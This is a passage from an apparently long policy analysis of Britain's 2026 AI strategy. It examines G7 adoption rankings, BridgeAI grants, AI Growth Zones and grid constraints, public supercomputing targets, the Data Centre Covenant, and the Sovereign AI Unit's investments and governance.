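Whatever the right number is, it measures what AI might add in total, not the return on government policy, and it does not depend on beating France or Germany. In the model, faster adoption would be worth about £23 billion a year by 2030, which is the difference between the middle path and the fast one.

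### Is Britain ahead?

Britain ranks between second and sixth in the G7 for AI adoption, depending on the measure. The widest comparison is Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used generative AI, using data from its own products adjusted for differences between countries. The last two columns of the table show the change since the second half of 2025, first in percentage points and then as a proportion of the earlier figure.

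| Country | Share using AI, early 2026 | Gain in points | Proportional growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 47.8% | 3.8 | 8.6% |
| Britain | 42.2% | 3.3 | 8.5% |
| Canada | 37.3% | 2.3 | 6.6% |
| United States | 31.3% | 3.0 | 10.6% |
| Germany | 31.1% | 2.5 | 8.7% |
| Italy | 30.2% | 2.4 | 8.6% |
| Japan | under 30% | 3.4 | over 12% |

Britain ranks second on level of use and third on the gain in points, behind France and Japan. It ranks sixth on proportional growth, although the four European countries are almost level. Proportional growth favours countries that start from a low level, which is why Japan does so well on it. Taken literally, "fastest adopting" refers to the growth columns, where Britain ranks lower than it does on level of use.

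The ranking is different for AI use at work. Bick and colleagues asked workers in five of the G7 countries whether they used generative AI for their jobs. In early 2026, 43% of American workers said yes, compared with 36.3% in Britain and 25.6% in Italy. The United States ranks first in this survey but fourth on Microsoft's measure. France, which leads on Microsoft's measure, is in the bottom three with Germany and Italy. American workers also spent 5.2% of their working hours using AI, about double the British share. Use at work had risen the most in the United States since the previous spring, by 3.6 percentage points.

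How British firms compare depends on which firms researchers contact and whom they ask. Early in 2025, 26% of German firms with 10 or more employees used AI, according to the EU's official survey. DSIT's figure for Britain at about the same time was 16%, but it included firms with as few as five employees, and smaller firms use AI less. In a separate survey of senior executives, 71% of British firms and 65% of German firms used AI. Bick and colleagues suspect that this survey's results are too high, partly because it seems to include too many large companies, at least in the United States. The British Chambers of Commerce found that about half of smaller firms used AI in early 2026, according to the Institute for Social and Economic Research's *Major jump in tech adoption*, but this was based on only 668 online responses.

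The wording of a survey question can affect the measured rate of AI adoption even more than the sample does. Across the EU, about five times as many firms use AI for some business purpose as use it to produce their goods or services. Until November 2025 the main American survey covered only use in production, which kept the official rate low.

The survey of workers is probably the best guide to the race Kendall described, because the researchers asked the same question in each country at the same time. It leaves out Canada and Japan. Among the other five G7 countries, Britain is a clear second, well ahead of France, Germany and Italy but far behind the United States.

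### A target without a measure

The government could have avoided much of this confusion by choosing a measure, but the speech, the press release and the June policy paper give neither a measure nor a date. The wording also varied. In the press release, Kendall vowed to make Britain the "leading" adopter, which suggests a high level of use, as well as the fastest. In March Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, spoke of the fastest rate of adoption, according to Hersey (2026) in *UK wants to lead G7 in AI adoption, finance minister says*. Soon afterwards Fernandes (2026), who runs Durham University's business school, welcomed the ambition in *Can the UK achieve the fastest AI adoption in the G7* but asked whether it was realistic. Fernandes thought success would depend on how well AI was built into firms, public services and regions.

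By June the government had at least described Britain's position. The policy paper put British firms level with those of Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium in using AI, and the country in the world's top 10 to 15 for use by individuals. That month Kendall said the goal was "well within our grasp". On Microsoft's figures, Britain could claim success by overtaking France, even if it still trailed the United States in workplace use.

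That would be a poor test of her argument. She had told her audience that the winners adopted technology broadly and deeply, without mentioning speed. A better test would be the share of working hours spent using AI, or the share of firms that have reorganised their work around it. The policy paper also argues that the real gains come from "deep adoption", which means redesigning how a business works, and that many firms still use AI for jobs such as drafting emails. In June, the ONS added questions on how widely firms use AI, and it aims to settle its priorities for measuring AI by March 2027.

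### BridgeAI, the summit and the £200 million

At Bloomberg, Kendall offered firms two main kinds of direct help. One was an expansion of BridgeAI, which gives firms advice and money to try AI and is run by Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. She expected it to support thousands of businesses by the end of the Parliament. The other was £5 million for each AI Growth Zone to help local firms adopt AI, a total of £20 million for the four zones she listed.

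On 8 June, the government held its first AI Adoption Summit at the Science Museum in London, for technology companies, trade unions and other employers. The trade body techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026) called it a deliberate shift from ambition to adoption. At the summit, Kendall announced a package of more than £200 million. Half of it was for BridgeAI, which will offer grants to pairs of companies, each made up of a British AI supplier and a business that wants to try its product in day-to-day operations.

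It is unclear how much of that half was new. Kendall spoke of expanding the scheme "to £100m", but the UK government's press release, *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*, describes expanding it "with £100m". The release also lists £53 million for other projects, including more places like Barnsley, which is testing AI across a whole town. The money for the Growth Zones appears again among the measures "announced today", although Kendall had announced it in January.

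The grants fit the Olympic approach better than the adoption target. Innovate UK originally aimed BridgeAI at sectors such as farming, construction and transport, where few firms used AI. The June paper redirects it to the eight sectors of the Industrial Strategy, which already use AI more than average. The programme is also small. Britain has roughly 1.4 million businesses with employees, so helping 14,000 of them adopt AI would raise the national rate by only one percentage point. The programme could raise the rate further if other firms copied the grant recipients.

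The plans published at the summit relied on firms copying examples of how others use AI. The government had appointed eight "AI champions", one for each Industrial Strategy sector, to find out what was hindering firms' adoption of AI. Firms most often told the champions that they could not see what to use AI for, which DSIT's survey had also found. Chris Dungey, the champion for advanced manufacturing, proposed "lighthouse factories" that would use AI throughout and show their suppliers how to use it. Katie Gallagher, the champion for digital technology, is to build a library of examples with techUK. The plan for financial services, one of the sectors where Kendall thought Britain strongest, was not ready in time. The government welcomed the plans but did not adopt them as policy.

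Showing managers what works will probably work better than the grants. Bick and colleagues found that differences in jobs, industries and firm sizes, which a government can do little to change in a few years, explain 55% of the gap in AI use between American and European workers. Once they also allowed for whether employers encouraged staff to use AI, almost the whole gap disappeared. Workers whose employers gave them AI tools were also much more likely to use them. Training by employers made no clear difference, which raises doubts about the free courses that the government had made the headline of Kendall's speech.

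## The Action Plan, AI Growth Zones and public computing

Kendall did not want Britain to compete on data centres, but much of her account of the Action Plan's first year was about buildings, machines and data. She said the government had delivered three-quarters of the plan, and that four AI Growth Zones would bring more than 10,000 jobs and £100 billion of investment. The three-quarters figure is accurate by the government's own generous definition of delivery. The £100 billion was a forecast for a much larger programme than the four zones.

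### What the government counts as met

On 29 January, the day after the speech, the government published an *AI Opportunities Action Plan* dashboard. Number 10's data science team built it, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*, and it shows 76% of the plan as complete, or 38 of its 50 actions. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report, published the same day, says more carefully that the government had "met our commitments against 38 of the 50 actions". Ministers made most of those commitments in January 2025, when they responded to Clifford's recommendations. So an action can apparently count as met once the government has done what it promised, even if the result Clifford wanted is years away.

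Some actions only required the government to publish something. Clifford asked for guidelines on making government datasets usable for AI, and the government issued them. Other actions, most clearly the growth zones, required it to set something up. The government had designated five zones, but the progress report still lists getting them "from designation to delivery" among the tasks ahead. The trade body techUK strongly welcomed the update in *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026) but wanted the government to concentrate on delivery in the coming year.

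The best example of a change patients might notice is in radiology. AI now helps to read a third of the NHS's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans, and the government says it has hit its target for spreading such tools nationally. Even this only measures use, and the progress report gives no figure for how much sooner patients get a diagnosis.

The government sometimes described plans as if it had already carried them out. In her foreword to the progress report, Kendall writes that the government has "launched world-leading trials of AI tutoring in schools". A few pages later, officials write that they have announced the trials and will invite bids for the work by March.

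On the day of the speech, MLex asked whether the count included actions that depend on regulators. The next morning, its *Regulatory aspects of national AI plan partially complete, UK govt says* (2026) reported that the government had met only some of them. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) put the share at half, and graded the plan as a whole "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus". The completed actions included funding for regulators to build their expertise. Work on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies may test a product with some rules relaxed, was unfinished, and the government had only asked for evidence on its main one, the AI Growth Lab. CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) reported that another action, reform of the copyright rules on mining text and data to train AI, had not begun.

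These gaps make the count more believable, since a government trying to inflate it could have counted the sandboxes as complete on the basis of a consultation. The count's weakness is what it measures. Feng Li of Bayes Business School described the anniversary as "a predictable flurry of reassurance" (Li, in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*). City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026) suggested that the money had arrived but questioned whether the "plumbing" was keeping up. Electricity is the main problem for data centres, and the growth zones are largely an attempt to solve it.

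### How an AI Growth Zone works

A growth zone is an area that can support data centres drawing more than 500 megawatts (MW). All the data centres in Britain together have a capacity of about 2,000 MW, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026).

The government designates sites for data centres and tries to clear obstacles, but leaves private companies to build them and pay for most of the work. DSIT's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) sets out the method. A Delivery Unit looks for sites and investors and takes them through an assessment. Each selected site gets an account manager and a taskforce of developers, utilities and officials, and its projects can draw on four kinds of help.

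DSIT called delays in connecting to the electricity grid the biggest obstacle. The queue is far too long, partly because developers have reserved capacity for data centres they may never build. The government wants to remove speculative projects and give AI Growth Zones priority for the capacity this frees, or reserve capacity for them at a particular connection point. It is also exploring ways to let developers build their own high-voltage lines instead of waiting for the network company. DSIT thought its reforms could bring power up to five years sooner.

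The government plans to discount electricity for data centres in some AI Growth Zones from April 2027. The discount will be up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. On windy days Scotland can generate more electricity than the lines to the south can carry, so the system operator pays wind farms to switch off and other power stations nearer the customers to switch on. A data centre in Scotland can use some of the surplus, and the discount is meant to pass on the resulting saving. DSIT estimated that a 500 MW data centre could save up to £80 million a year, which is about right for a Scottish one running at three-quarters of full power.

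Councils in England must now give substantial weight to the national need for data centres when deciding planning applications. DSIT set aside £4.5 million for a team of specialists to help councils with applications. Ministers can take over a decision, and developers of very large projects can choose to apply to the Secretary of State instead of the council.

English councils will keep all the growth in business rates (the tax on commercial property) from an AI Growth Zone for 25 years. DSIT expected this to be worth £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site.

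The package varies by location. The planning and tax changes apply in England, while the discount covers only Scotland and two parts of northern England. Of the five zones, only the North East can use all four kinds of help. The two Welsh zones get priority for grid connections but no discount, and the Welsh government is responsible for their planning rules.

### The five zones in late 2026

Kendall listed four zones at Bloomberg and promised more "very soon". The government added Lanarkshire the following day. It planned to designate a few more, but there were still only five in late November.

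| Zone | Plan | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Culham, Oxfordshire | The first zone, with up to 500 MW on a public research site | In February the government was still exploring small nuclear reactors and renewables to power it |
| North East | An OpenAI project at Cobalt Park in North Tyneside, and a £10 billion campus at Blyth | OpenAI shelved its project in April; the Blyth campus could hold up to ten data centres |
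| North Wales | Data centres near new small nuclear reactors | The reactors do not yet exist |
| South Wales | Several sites, including a campus of ten data centres at Bridgend | The Bridgend campus had planning permission by May |
| Lanarkshire | Up to 500 MW, built by DataVita with the American company CoreWeave | In August DataVita secured about £300 million of loans for two data centres |

The most prominent failure was Stargate UK, the project at Cobalt Park. Ministers had announced it during Trump's state visit in September 2025, as a smaller counterpart to OpenAI's $500 billion programme of American data centres. OpenAI was to work with Nvidia and the British company Nscale, but shelved the project, blaming British regulation and energy costs.

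In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited the site (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). The Chinese technology site IT Home reported in *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”* (IT之家, 2026) that the Guardian had also found no record in official documents of either OpenAI or Nscale meeting the local authorities. People who knew about the preparations said the government had pushed the companies together because it needed a big announcement for Trump's visit. Nscale replied that its chief commercial officer had been to North Tyneside, and OpenAI said it was still assessing the project and would go ahead when conditions were right.

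Lanarkshire has made more progress. The Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) also announced that the computer maker Dell would set up a Scottish base. Telecompaper's *DataVita secures GBP 300 mln for data centres* reports that a group of banks agreed to lend the £300 million after the National Wealth Fund, a state investor, guaranteed £202 million. Taxpayers therefore carry much of the risk on the first stage of a private investment, which is less than 4% of the £8.2 billion promised for the zone.

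A third troubled project, Nscale's planned £2 billion data centre at Loughton in Essex, is outside the zones. Microsoft had agreed to lease computing capacity there but withdrew in October 2026, as Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026) reported. The date for a grid connection had slipped into the 2030s, according to Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, though Nscale said it remained committed. Loughton supports the government's view that the grid is the main obstacle. It is weaker evidence on whether the zones will overcome that obstacle, since energy costs also helped to stop the project at Cobalt Park, which is in a zone.

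### From £100 billion to £28.2 billion

Kendall cited four zones, more than 10,000 jobs and £100 billion of investment. A day later, the progress report cited five zones, more than 15,000 jobs and £28.2 billion. The extra zone, Lanarkshire, was promised 3,400 jobs, which explains some of the increase in jobs but not why the investment figure was over £70 billion lower.

The two sums differ because they measure different things. The £100 billion comes from DSIT's November paper, which forecast that its reforms would unlock "up to" that much additional investment across the whole growth zone programme, including zones that ministers had not yet chosen. Kendall left out "up to" and applied the forecast to only four places. The £28.2 billion is closer to what companies had said they would spend in the five zones. POST's *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?*, a briefing by Parliament's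 science office, calls it "planned investment", which is a better description than the progress report's claim that the zones were already "generating" it.

Subtracting Lanarkshire's £8.2 billion from the smaller figure leaves exactly £20 billion for the other four zones. That is very probably £10 billion for the Blyth campus and the £10 billion that the American company Vantage Data Centers promised for South Wales. If so, the total includes nothing for Culham or North Wales. It must also leave out most of the £30 billion that ministers had advertised for the North East, which is more than the total for all five zones. The Guardian found that £20 billion of that £30 billion was purely hypothetical. The January figure was therefore already a more cautious estimate than the announcements behind it.

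Some of the £28.2 billion would probably have come without the zones, and the government has not estimated how much. The American investment firm Blackstone announced its £10 billion for Blyth in September 2024, four months before the Action Plan. David Powell, a blogger critical of the policy, argues in EuropeanPowell's *Zoned by the Applicants* (2026) that the zones followed sites developers had already picked. To some extent they had to, because a zone needs a willing developer.

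### Which jobs would last

Within a week, ministers presented the figure of 15,000 jobs as a forecast maximum, as a minimum and as jobs already being created. Narayan told Parliament that the zones were "expected to support up to 15,000 jobs" (UK Parliament's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone Designation and Delivery Update* (2026)). The progress report, published the same day, described the zones as creating more than 15,000. On 4 February Kendall told MPs that AI was already creating jobs, "such as the 15,000 new jobs in our five AI growth zones", in exchanges published by Westminster Brief.

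Most of the jobs will probably be temporary or outside the data centres. Clark and colleagues describe data centres as highly automated, with few jobs for their size and cost. The £10 billion Blyth campus should have 400 full-time jobs on site, or one for every £25 million invested. At the same rate, £28.2 billion would produce about 1,100 permanent jobs on site. Other campuses may employ more people for the money, and suppliers and nearby firms will take on staff too, but they would have to hire a great many people to bring the total to 15,000. Most of the rest are construction jobs, which may last for years at a big site but end when it is complete.

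Ministers led with jobs, which are among the weakest of the zones' benefits. The better case for them is that British hospitals, banks and armed forces need computing capacity within the country, and that the zones would bring in tax. DSIT estimates that a completed site would bring in £5 million to £10 million a year, which could pay for a noticeable share of a small council's services.

### The public supercomputers

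The government pays for some computing itself through its AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and start-ups free computing time. Kendall said the resource would grow twentyfold, backed by £1 billion.

The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* infographic shows public AI capacity rising from 2 exaFLOPs in 2024 to 21 in 2025, with a target of 420 for 2030. An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second. Almost all of the 2025 increase came from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that the University of Bristol switched on in July 2025. Since 420 is 20 times 21, the government must be measuring its twentyfold increase from a baseline that already includes Isambard-AI, yet the progress report cites the machine as evidence that the government is "already making good" on the target.

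This way of counting makes the target ambitious. If officials had counted from the 2024 level, the target would be only 40 exaFLOPs and the government would already be halfway there. Under the baseline they chose, it still has to add 399 exaFLOPs.

The next addition is at Cambridge, where the government is spending £36 million to make the university's Dawn supercomputer six times as powerful, with a target date of spring 2026. Dawn was already running in 2024, when the UK's total public capacity was 2 exaFLOPs, so the upgrade can add at most 10 exaFLOPs. The government has also earmarked up to £250 million to rent cloud capacity from companies. Most of the capacity for 2030 will have to come from machines that did not exist when Kendall spoke.

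Even 420 exaFLOPs would be modest by technology companies' standards. Isambard-AI has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, so the target is equivalent to roughly 110,000 of those chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone has the equivalent of more than 40 times as many. Public machines on that scale are useful for university research and for start-ups that can't afford to rent computing power, but they would not let Britain train models to rival the American ones.

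The largest single commitment is up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The previous Conservative government had promised one in 2023. Labour shelved it in August 2024, saying its predecessors had not set aside the money, and revived it in June 2025. Researchers will use the supercomputer for AI and for other science, from climate modelling to materials design. The government plans to connect it to a secure store of large datasets at the university, so that researchers can run models on sensitive health records without taking copies away.

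The Edinburgh machine also explains most of the gap between Kendall's and Starmer's budget figures. Kendall tied £1 billion to the AI Research Resource and listed Edinburgh separately. In the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report, Starmer wrote that the government had committed £2 billion to expand the country's compute twentyfold. His figure covers all public computing. Edinburgh's £750 million brings Kendall's figure to £1.75 billion, and rounding and smaller projects probably account for the rest. Starmer's sentence is misleading because the twentyfold target applies to only part of the £2 billion.

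### Public data

Kendall also cited two services that are meant to give researchers and companies better access to public data. The National Data Library, which has over £100 million in funding, is supposed to make government datasets easier to find, combine and use. techUK's *Government plans to maximise public sector data* (2026) reported that the library announced five trial projects and a survey on what data people wanted in the week of the speech. The government and the medical charity Wellcome have committed up to £600 million to the Health Data Research Service, which is to provide a single, secure point of access to health records from across the country. It appointed its chief executive, Melanie Ivarsson, in January 2026. Both services were therefore at an early stage when Kendall said that Britain was "responsibly unlocking" its data.

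### Power and water

Data centres use about 2.5% of Britain's electricity, and Clark and colleagues report that their consumption should rise fourfold by 2030. Energy UK, the trade body for energy companies, cites projections that data centres could account for 12% of all demand in Great Britain by 2050 (*Response to Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres*, 2026). Critics fear that households will pay for the extra power lines and that the growth will make climate targets harder to reach.

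On bills, the government replies that a big new customer spreads the grid's large fixed costs over more units of electricity. This argument is sound where the network has spare capacity. It is much weaker where the network company has to build new lines mainly for the data centre, unless the data centre pays for them. The discounts are based on the same reasoning and are a sensible way to steer demand towards Scottish wind, but they can't help at Culham or in Wales.

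The long queue is a problem for everyone who needs a connection, including factories and housing estates. In February 2026 Ofgem, the energy regulator, consulted on making data centre developers show that they are ready to build. The resulting proposals, which the law firm Burges Salmon has followed, include a commitment fee for data centres. The fee should deter developers who are only reserving a place, and it may be the most useful of these reforms because it would free capacity without building new lines.

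Water use is a more local problem. Some data centres cool their machines by evaporating large amounts of water, while others recirculate it in a closed loop, which generally takes more electricity. The choice matters most in dry areas such as the Thames Valley, where the Culham zone is.

### Local consent and the Data Centre Covenant

Opposition grew during 2026 as companies applied to build data centres. In *The Data Centre Land Grab* (2026), the same blogger, Powell, complained that developers had felled ancient oaks on green belt land in North Lanarkshire, and that people in Bridgend "had no say" over the ten data centres on the site of a former Ford engine plant. The second complaint goes too far, because residents can comment on planning applications. But Powell is right that the government has made local objections count for less. Councils in England must weigh them against a national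 need that ministers have already declared, and ministers can take over the decision. The law firm Travers Smith says in *Planning Data Centres in the UK* that the largest projects will have a strong presumption in favour of consent.

The Burnham government's answer was the Data Centre Covenant, which the new Chancellor, John Healey, published with his Budget on 28 October. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) sets five tests for data centres:

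1. They should pay for any energy costs they create, so that other customers do not.
2. They should invest in the local area. Developers of "strategic" data centres must agree a Local Benefit Plan with the community.
3. They should meet high environmental standards. A new data centre should use no more than 1.3 units of electricity in total for every unit that goes to the computers, and should pass its waste heat to nearby buildings where it can.
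4. They should create lasting local jobs and paid apprenticeships, and favour British suppliers.
5. They should strengthen Britain's security.

The Covenant is voluntary, but developers of strategic data centres that pass the tests get help with planning and a faster grid connection. This is a strong incentive, because they may otherwise have to wait into the 2030s to connect. The tests also cover the main complaints about money. In Lanarkshire, developers have promised the community £540 million over 15 years, or £36 million a year, which gives an idea of what a local plan might be worth.

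The Treasury left important details open. It had not defined which data centres are strategic, as Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026) pointed out. The local plans must contain "substantial investment", with no minimum. Woollacott (2026), in *Data Centre Covenant*, asked whether the scheme would make much difference. Sean Langford of the energy supplier SmartestEnergy thought it would work only if suppliers, developers and operators planned the growth together (*The Data Centre Covenant's missing piece*, 2026). His company has an interest in being part of that planning, but his point is fair, because a promise to pay for energy does not by itself produce any.

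One of the rewards also conflicts with the tests. Clark and colleagues note that "exceptionally strategic" data centres may generate their own power on site, for example with gas turbines, while they wait for the grid, which could take years. That would get them running sooner, but it would also increase emissions from projects that are supposed to meet the highest environmental standards.

The government is in a hurry because it published a target with the Covenant of 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030. That is three times the capacity of all the data centres Britain has now, including those that do no AI work. If each of the five zones reached 500 MW, they would supply 2.5 GW between them. *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* (Chen, 2026) reports that the growth minister told opponents in November that the building would continue because data centres were "essential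 infrastructure".

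## The Sovereign AI Unit and support for British AI companies

Kendall also wanted British companies to build more of the AI that runs in those data centres. She told the Bloomberg audience that Britain is good at starting technology companies but too often loses them as they grow, especially to the United States. Her main remedy was the Sovereign AI Unit, with up to £500 million to spend. By late November 2026 it had bought stakes in at least seven companies, and ministers had added government contracts and a plan for AI chips. The unit's usual investment is too small for the problem Kendall described, and its free computing time and contracts may help a young company more than its money.

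### Two figures on growth

Kendall said that British AI start-ups raised £6 billion in 2025, up 80% on 2024. The Sovereign AI Unit's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) gives almost the same total, $7.9 billion, but reports that funding doubled. Stanford HAI's figure for private AI investment in Britain, $5.9 billion, is a quarter lower than the unit's. These totals depend on which companies the researchers count as AI firms and as British, so the 80% is one estimate among several. The record total includes money from American investors, so it doesn't disprove the scale-up problem.

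She also said that the AI sector grew 23 times faster than the economy as a whole, but did not say whether she meant sales, jobs or output. The economy grew by a little over 1% in 2025, so the sector probably grew by between 25% and 30%. That is fast, but the multiple is large mainly because the economy grew slowly. If the economy had grown by 3%, the same growth in the AI sector would have been only about ten times faster.

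### Tax breaks for staff, investors and new listings

Kendall listed three tax changes from the November 2025 Budget. The first was to the Enterprise Management Incentive, a share option scheme. A start-up that can't match Google's salaries can offer an engineer the right to buy shares later at today's price. If the shares rise from £1 to £10, the engineer makes £9 on each, and under the scheme that gain is usually subject to capital gains tax, at a lower rate than income tax. Companies used to lose access to the scheme once they had 250 staff or £30 million in assets. The Budget raised those limits to 500 staff and £120 million, which helps companies of about the size at which Kendall thought Britain was losing them.

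The second change was to the venture capital schemes, which give people income tax relief for investing in small, risky companies, either directly or through a listed fund called a venture capital trust. The Budget doubled the amount a company can raise this way to £10 million a year, or £20 million if it does a lot of research. Kendall did not mention that the same Budget cut the relief for investing in a venture capital trust from 30% of the investment to 20%, which gives people less reason to invest in one.

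The last change was to stamp duty reserve tax, which buyers of British shares normally pay at 0.5% of the price. The Budget exempted shares in newly listed companies for three years. This saves an investor £5 on a £1,000 purchase, which is unlikely to decide whether a founder lists in London or New York. It doesn't help a company that stays private while it raises its largest sums.

### How much autonomy the unit has

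The government launched the unit on 16 April 2026 at the offices of Wayve, a British self-driving car company. James Wise, a partner at the London venture capital firm Balderton Capital, chairs it. Kendall told the guests that an investment committee would decide whom to back, "free from political interference" (*Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, 2026).

In a parliamentary answer the following month, *Sovereign AI Fund*, Narayan (2026) explained that ministers set the unit's mission, budget and appetite for risk, and answer to Parliament for it. The investment committee chooses the companies under powers delegated, up to a set limit, by the board of British Technology Investments Ltd, a company the government already owned. The committee reports every month to that board and to a separate strategy board. The "maximum autonomy" that Kendall announced at Bloomberg therefore covers the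 choice of companies but not the unit's budget or mission, which is reasonable for a public fund.

The unit usually invests between £1 million and £10 million, on market terms and alongside private investors. Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups* lists five fields: computing infrastructure, new kinds of AI model, health, scientific discovery, and safety and assurance. According to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, a company that wants computing time has to show that its work matters to British capability, is technically good, can grow, and needs a lot of computing power.

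Each successful applicant can get up to a million AI chip-hours of computing time, equivalent to using all of Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer, for about eight days. Companies the unit invests in get visa decisions within one working day, and the first ten visas for researchers are free. A foreign start-up that wants to become a British company can have its legal fees paid. The unit also funds datasets, automated laboratories and other resources that many firms could use. The International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026), a note for American exporters, puts the first of these grants at between $1.3 million and $12 million.

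### The managing partner's interests

Suzanne Ashman, a venture capitalist, runs the unit as managing partner and chairs the investment committee. In May an MP asked how the government had made sure that personal or political connections did not influence the appointment, including links to "former senior political figures". The question did not include any names. Ashman is married to Euan Blair, a son of the former prime minister Tony Blair. Euan Blair founded Multiverse, a training company that Kendall had named at Bloomberg as a partner in her skills programme.

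Narayan replied that more than 60 people had applied, that the selection had five stages over three months, and that ministers had played no part. Ashman stays out of any decision that involves her own interests, under terms agreed with DSIT's most senior official.

In August the unit published its *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026), which repeats these assurances but does not list any interests, so nobody outside government can check which decisions she should leave to others. The document also covers only Ashman, although Wise's firm invests in the same kind of company as the unit. Publishing a list of both people's holdings would resolve most of these concerns.

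### What the unit has bought

The unit's first investment, announced on the day of the launch, was in Callosum, a company founded by two Cambridge PhDs (DSIT, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, 2026). Its next was in Ineffable Intelligence, whose founder, David Silver, led the Google DeepMind team behind AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go. The state-owned British Business Bank invested separately in the company (DSIT, *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, 2026). The unit does not disclose the size of its own investments, which it considers commercially sensitive, so the only public figures are for whole funding rounds.

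| Company | What it is developing | Announced in 2026 | Public figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum | Software that lets different kinds of chip work as one system | 16 April | None |
| Ineffable Intelligence | AI that learns from its own experience instead of human data | 27 April | None |
| Isomorphic Labs | AI for designing medicines | 12 May | None |
| Olix | AI chips | Apparently 3 August | None |
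| Fractile | AI chips | 11 November | Round of over £500 million, company valued at over £5 billion |
| Agon | Simulated battlefields for testing military AI | 23 November | Round of $70 million, company valued at $450 million |

The unit has also invested in a start-up called Augur.

The unit's typical investment buys only a small stake, judging by the figures for Fractile in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). If the unit put in its usual maximum of £10 million, it supplied no more than 2% of the round and owns about 0.2% of the company. Fractile's other investors include two American venture firms and CapitalG, the growth fund of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The unit may have more influence at Agon, where £10 million would buy about 3%. A state fund that backs security technology also joined Agon's round, according to the Cabinet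 Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026).

Isomorphic Labs is an odd choice for a fund meant to reduce dependence on American technology companies. DSIT's *Government’s Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company* (2026) emphasises that Demis Hassabis founded it in London, but it has been part of Alphabet since he founded it in 2021. The jobs and research are in Britain, but much of the profit will go to California if its drugs succeed.

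Six more companies received computing time at the launch. Prima Mente studies brain diseases, Twig Bio designs microbes for manufacturing, Cursive works on AI agents that improve with use, and Doubleword helps businesses run AI models cheaply. Cosine makes coding tools for defence customers that must keep their data on site. Odyssey, which builds models of how the physical world behaves, has much of its operation in California. The unit signed a right of first refusal with five companies, so it can claim a place in their next funding round. This is a sensible use of a public supercomputer, because the public gets a chance to share in any success it helps produce.

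There are early signs that the computing time is useful. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* reports that Doubleword can run models on Isambard-AI for 90% to 95% less than other leading providers. But the university runs the machine, so it has an interest in promoting it, and a company's costs are hard to compare with its competitors' when it gets the hardware free.

### Who has run it since DSIT closed

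The investors stayed when Burnham abolished DSIT in July. In June, Sovereign AI listed its team as Wise, Ashman, Joséphine Kant and Will Bushby. Kant and Bushby were still speaking for the unit in November.

It is less clear which department is in charge. The Cabinet Office has announced the investments since August, starting with *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026), and Narayan is the minister quoted. It made two of the announcements jointly with the business department. Narayan is probably responsible for the unit day to day. But when DSIT was broken up, AI investment went to Reynolds at the business department and AI strategy went to Haigh, and the unit does both.

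### Buying British

Kendall promised at Bloomberg to change procurement rules so that more firms could win government contracts, and to "buy British wherever we can". Trade agreements limit how far ministers can favour British firms, because they require Britain to treat bidders from many countries, including the United States, equally for larger contracts.

The clearest result so far is a £100 million scheme that Healey launched at a G20 meeting in North Carolina on 31 August. *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) describes its first four competitions. Firms can bid to make the NHS more productive, connect AI to military systems, get more out of public supercomputers, or help organisations control the risks of AI agents. The scheme is open only to start-ups and smaller companies registered in the UK. The government will pay some of the money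 up front where a small firm needs it, and winners keep the intellectual property, so they can sell the product elsewhere.

Start-ups often need a first customer as much as they need investors. If a hospital has used a product for a year, that is good evidence for the next buyer. But the scheme's contracts pay for demonstrations and don't guarantee later orders. The value of the promise made at Bloomberg will depend on the state's ordinary contracts, and Narayan pointed out that the state spends billions on procurement every year.

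### The £1.1 billion hardware plan

In June, Starmer announced a strategy for British computing power, with £1.1 billion for the chip industry, as Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) reported. Kendall presented the plan at London Tech Week the next day under the slogan "Brit-maxxing". City AM's *Liz Kendall hails ‘Brit-maxxing’ as Labour bets £1.1bn on AI chip race* lists £750 million for a supercomputer that mixes different types of chip, £400 million in commitments to buy from new British chipmakers, £120 million for hardware innovation and £80 million for skills.

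Those parts come to £1.35 billion, so some money must be counted twice. The most likely overlap is British chips bought for the supercomputer. Blackman (2026), in *UK pumps money into sovereign AI*, identifies the supercomputer as the one already planned for Edinburgh. If so, only about £350 million of the £1.1 billion was new money.

The government's commitment to buy chips is still the best idea in the plan. A new chip company has high costs before its first sale, and customers hesitate to leave Nvidia for an untested product. A promised order reduces investors' risk, and if the government pays only for chips that perform, officials do not have to decide in advance whose design will work.

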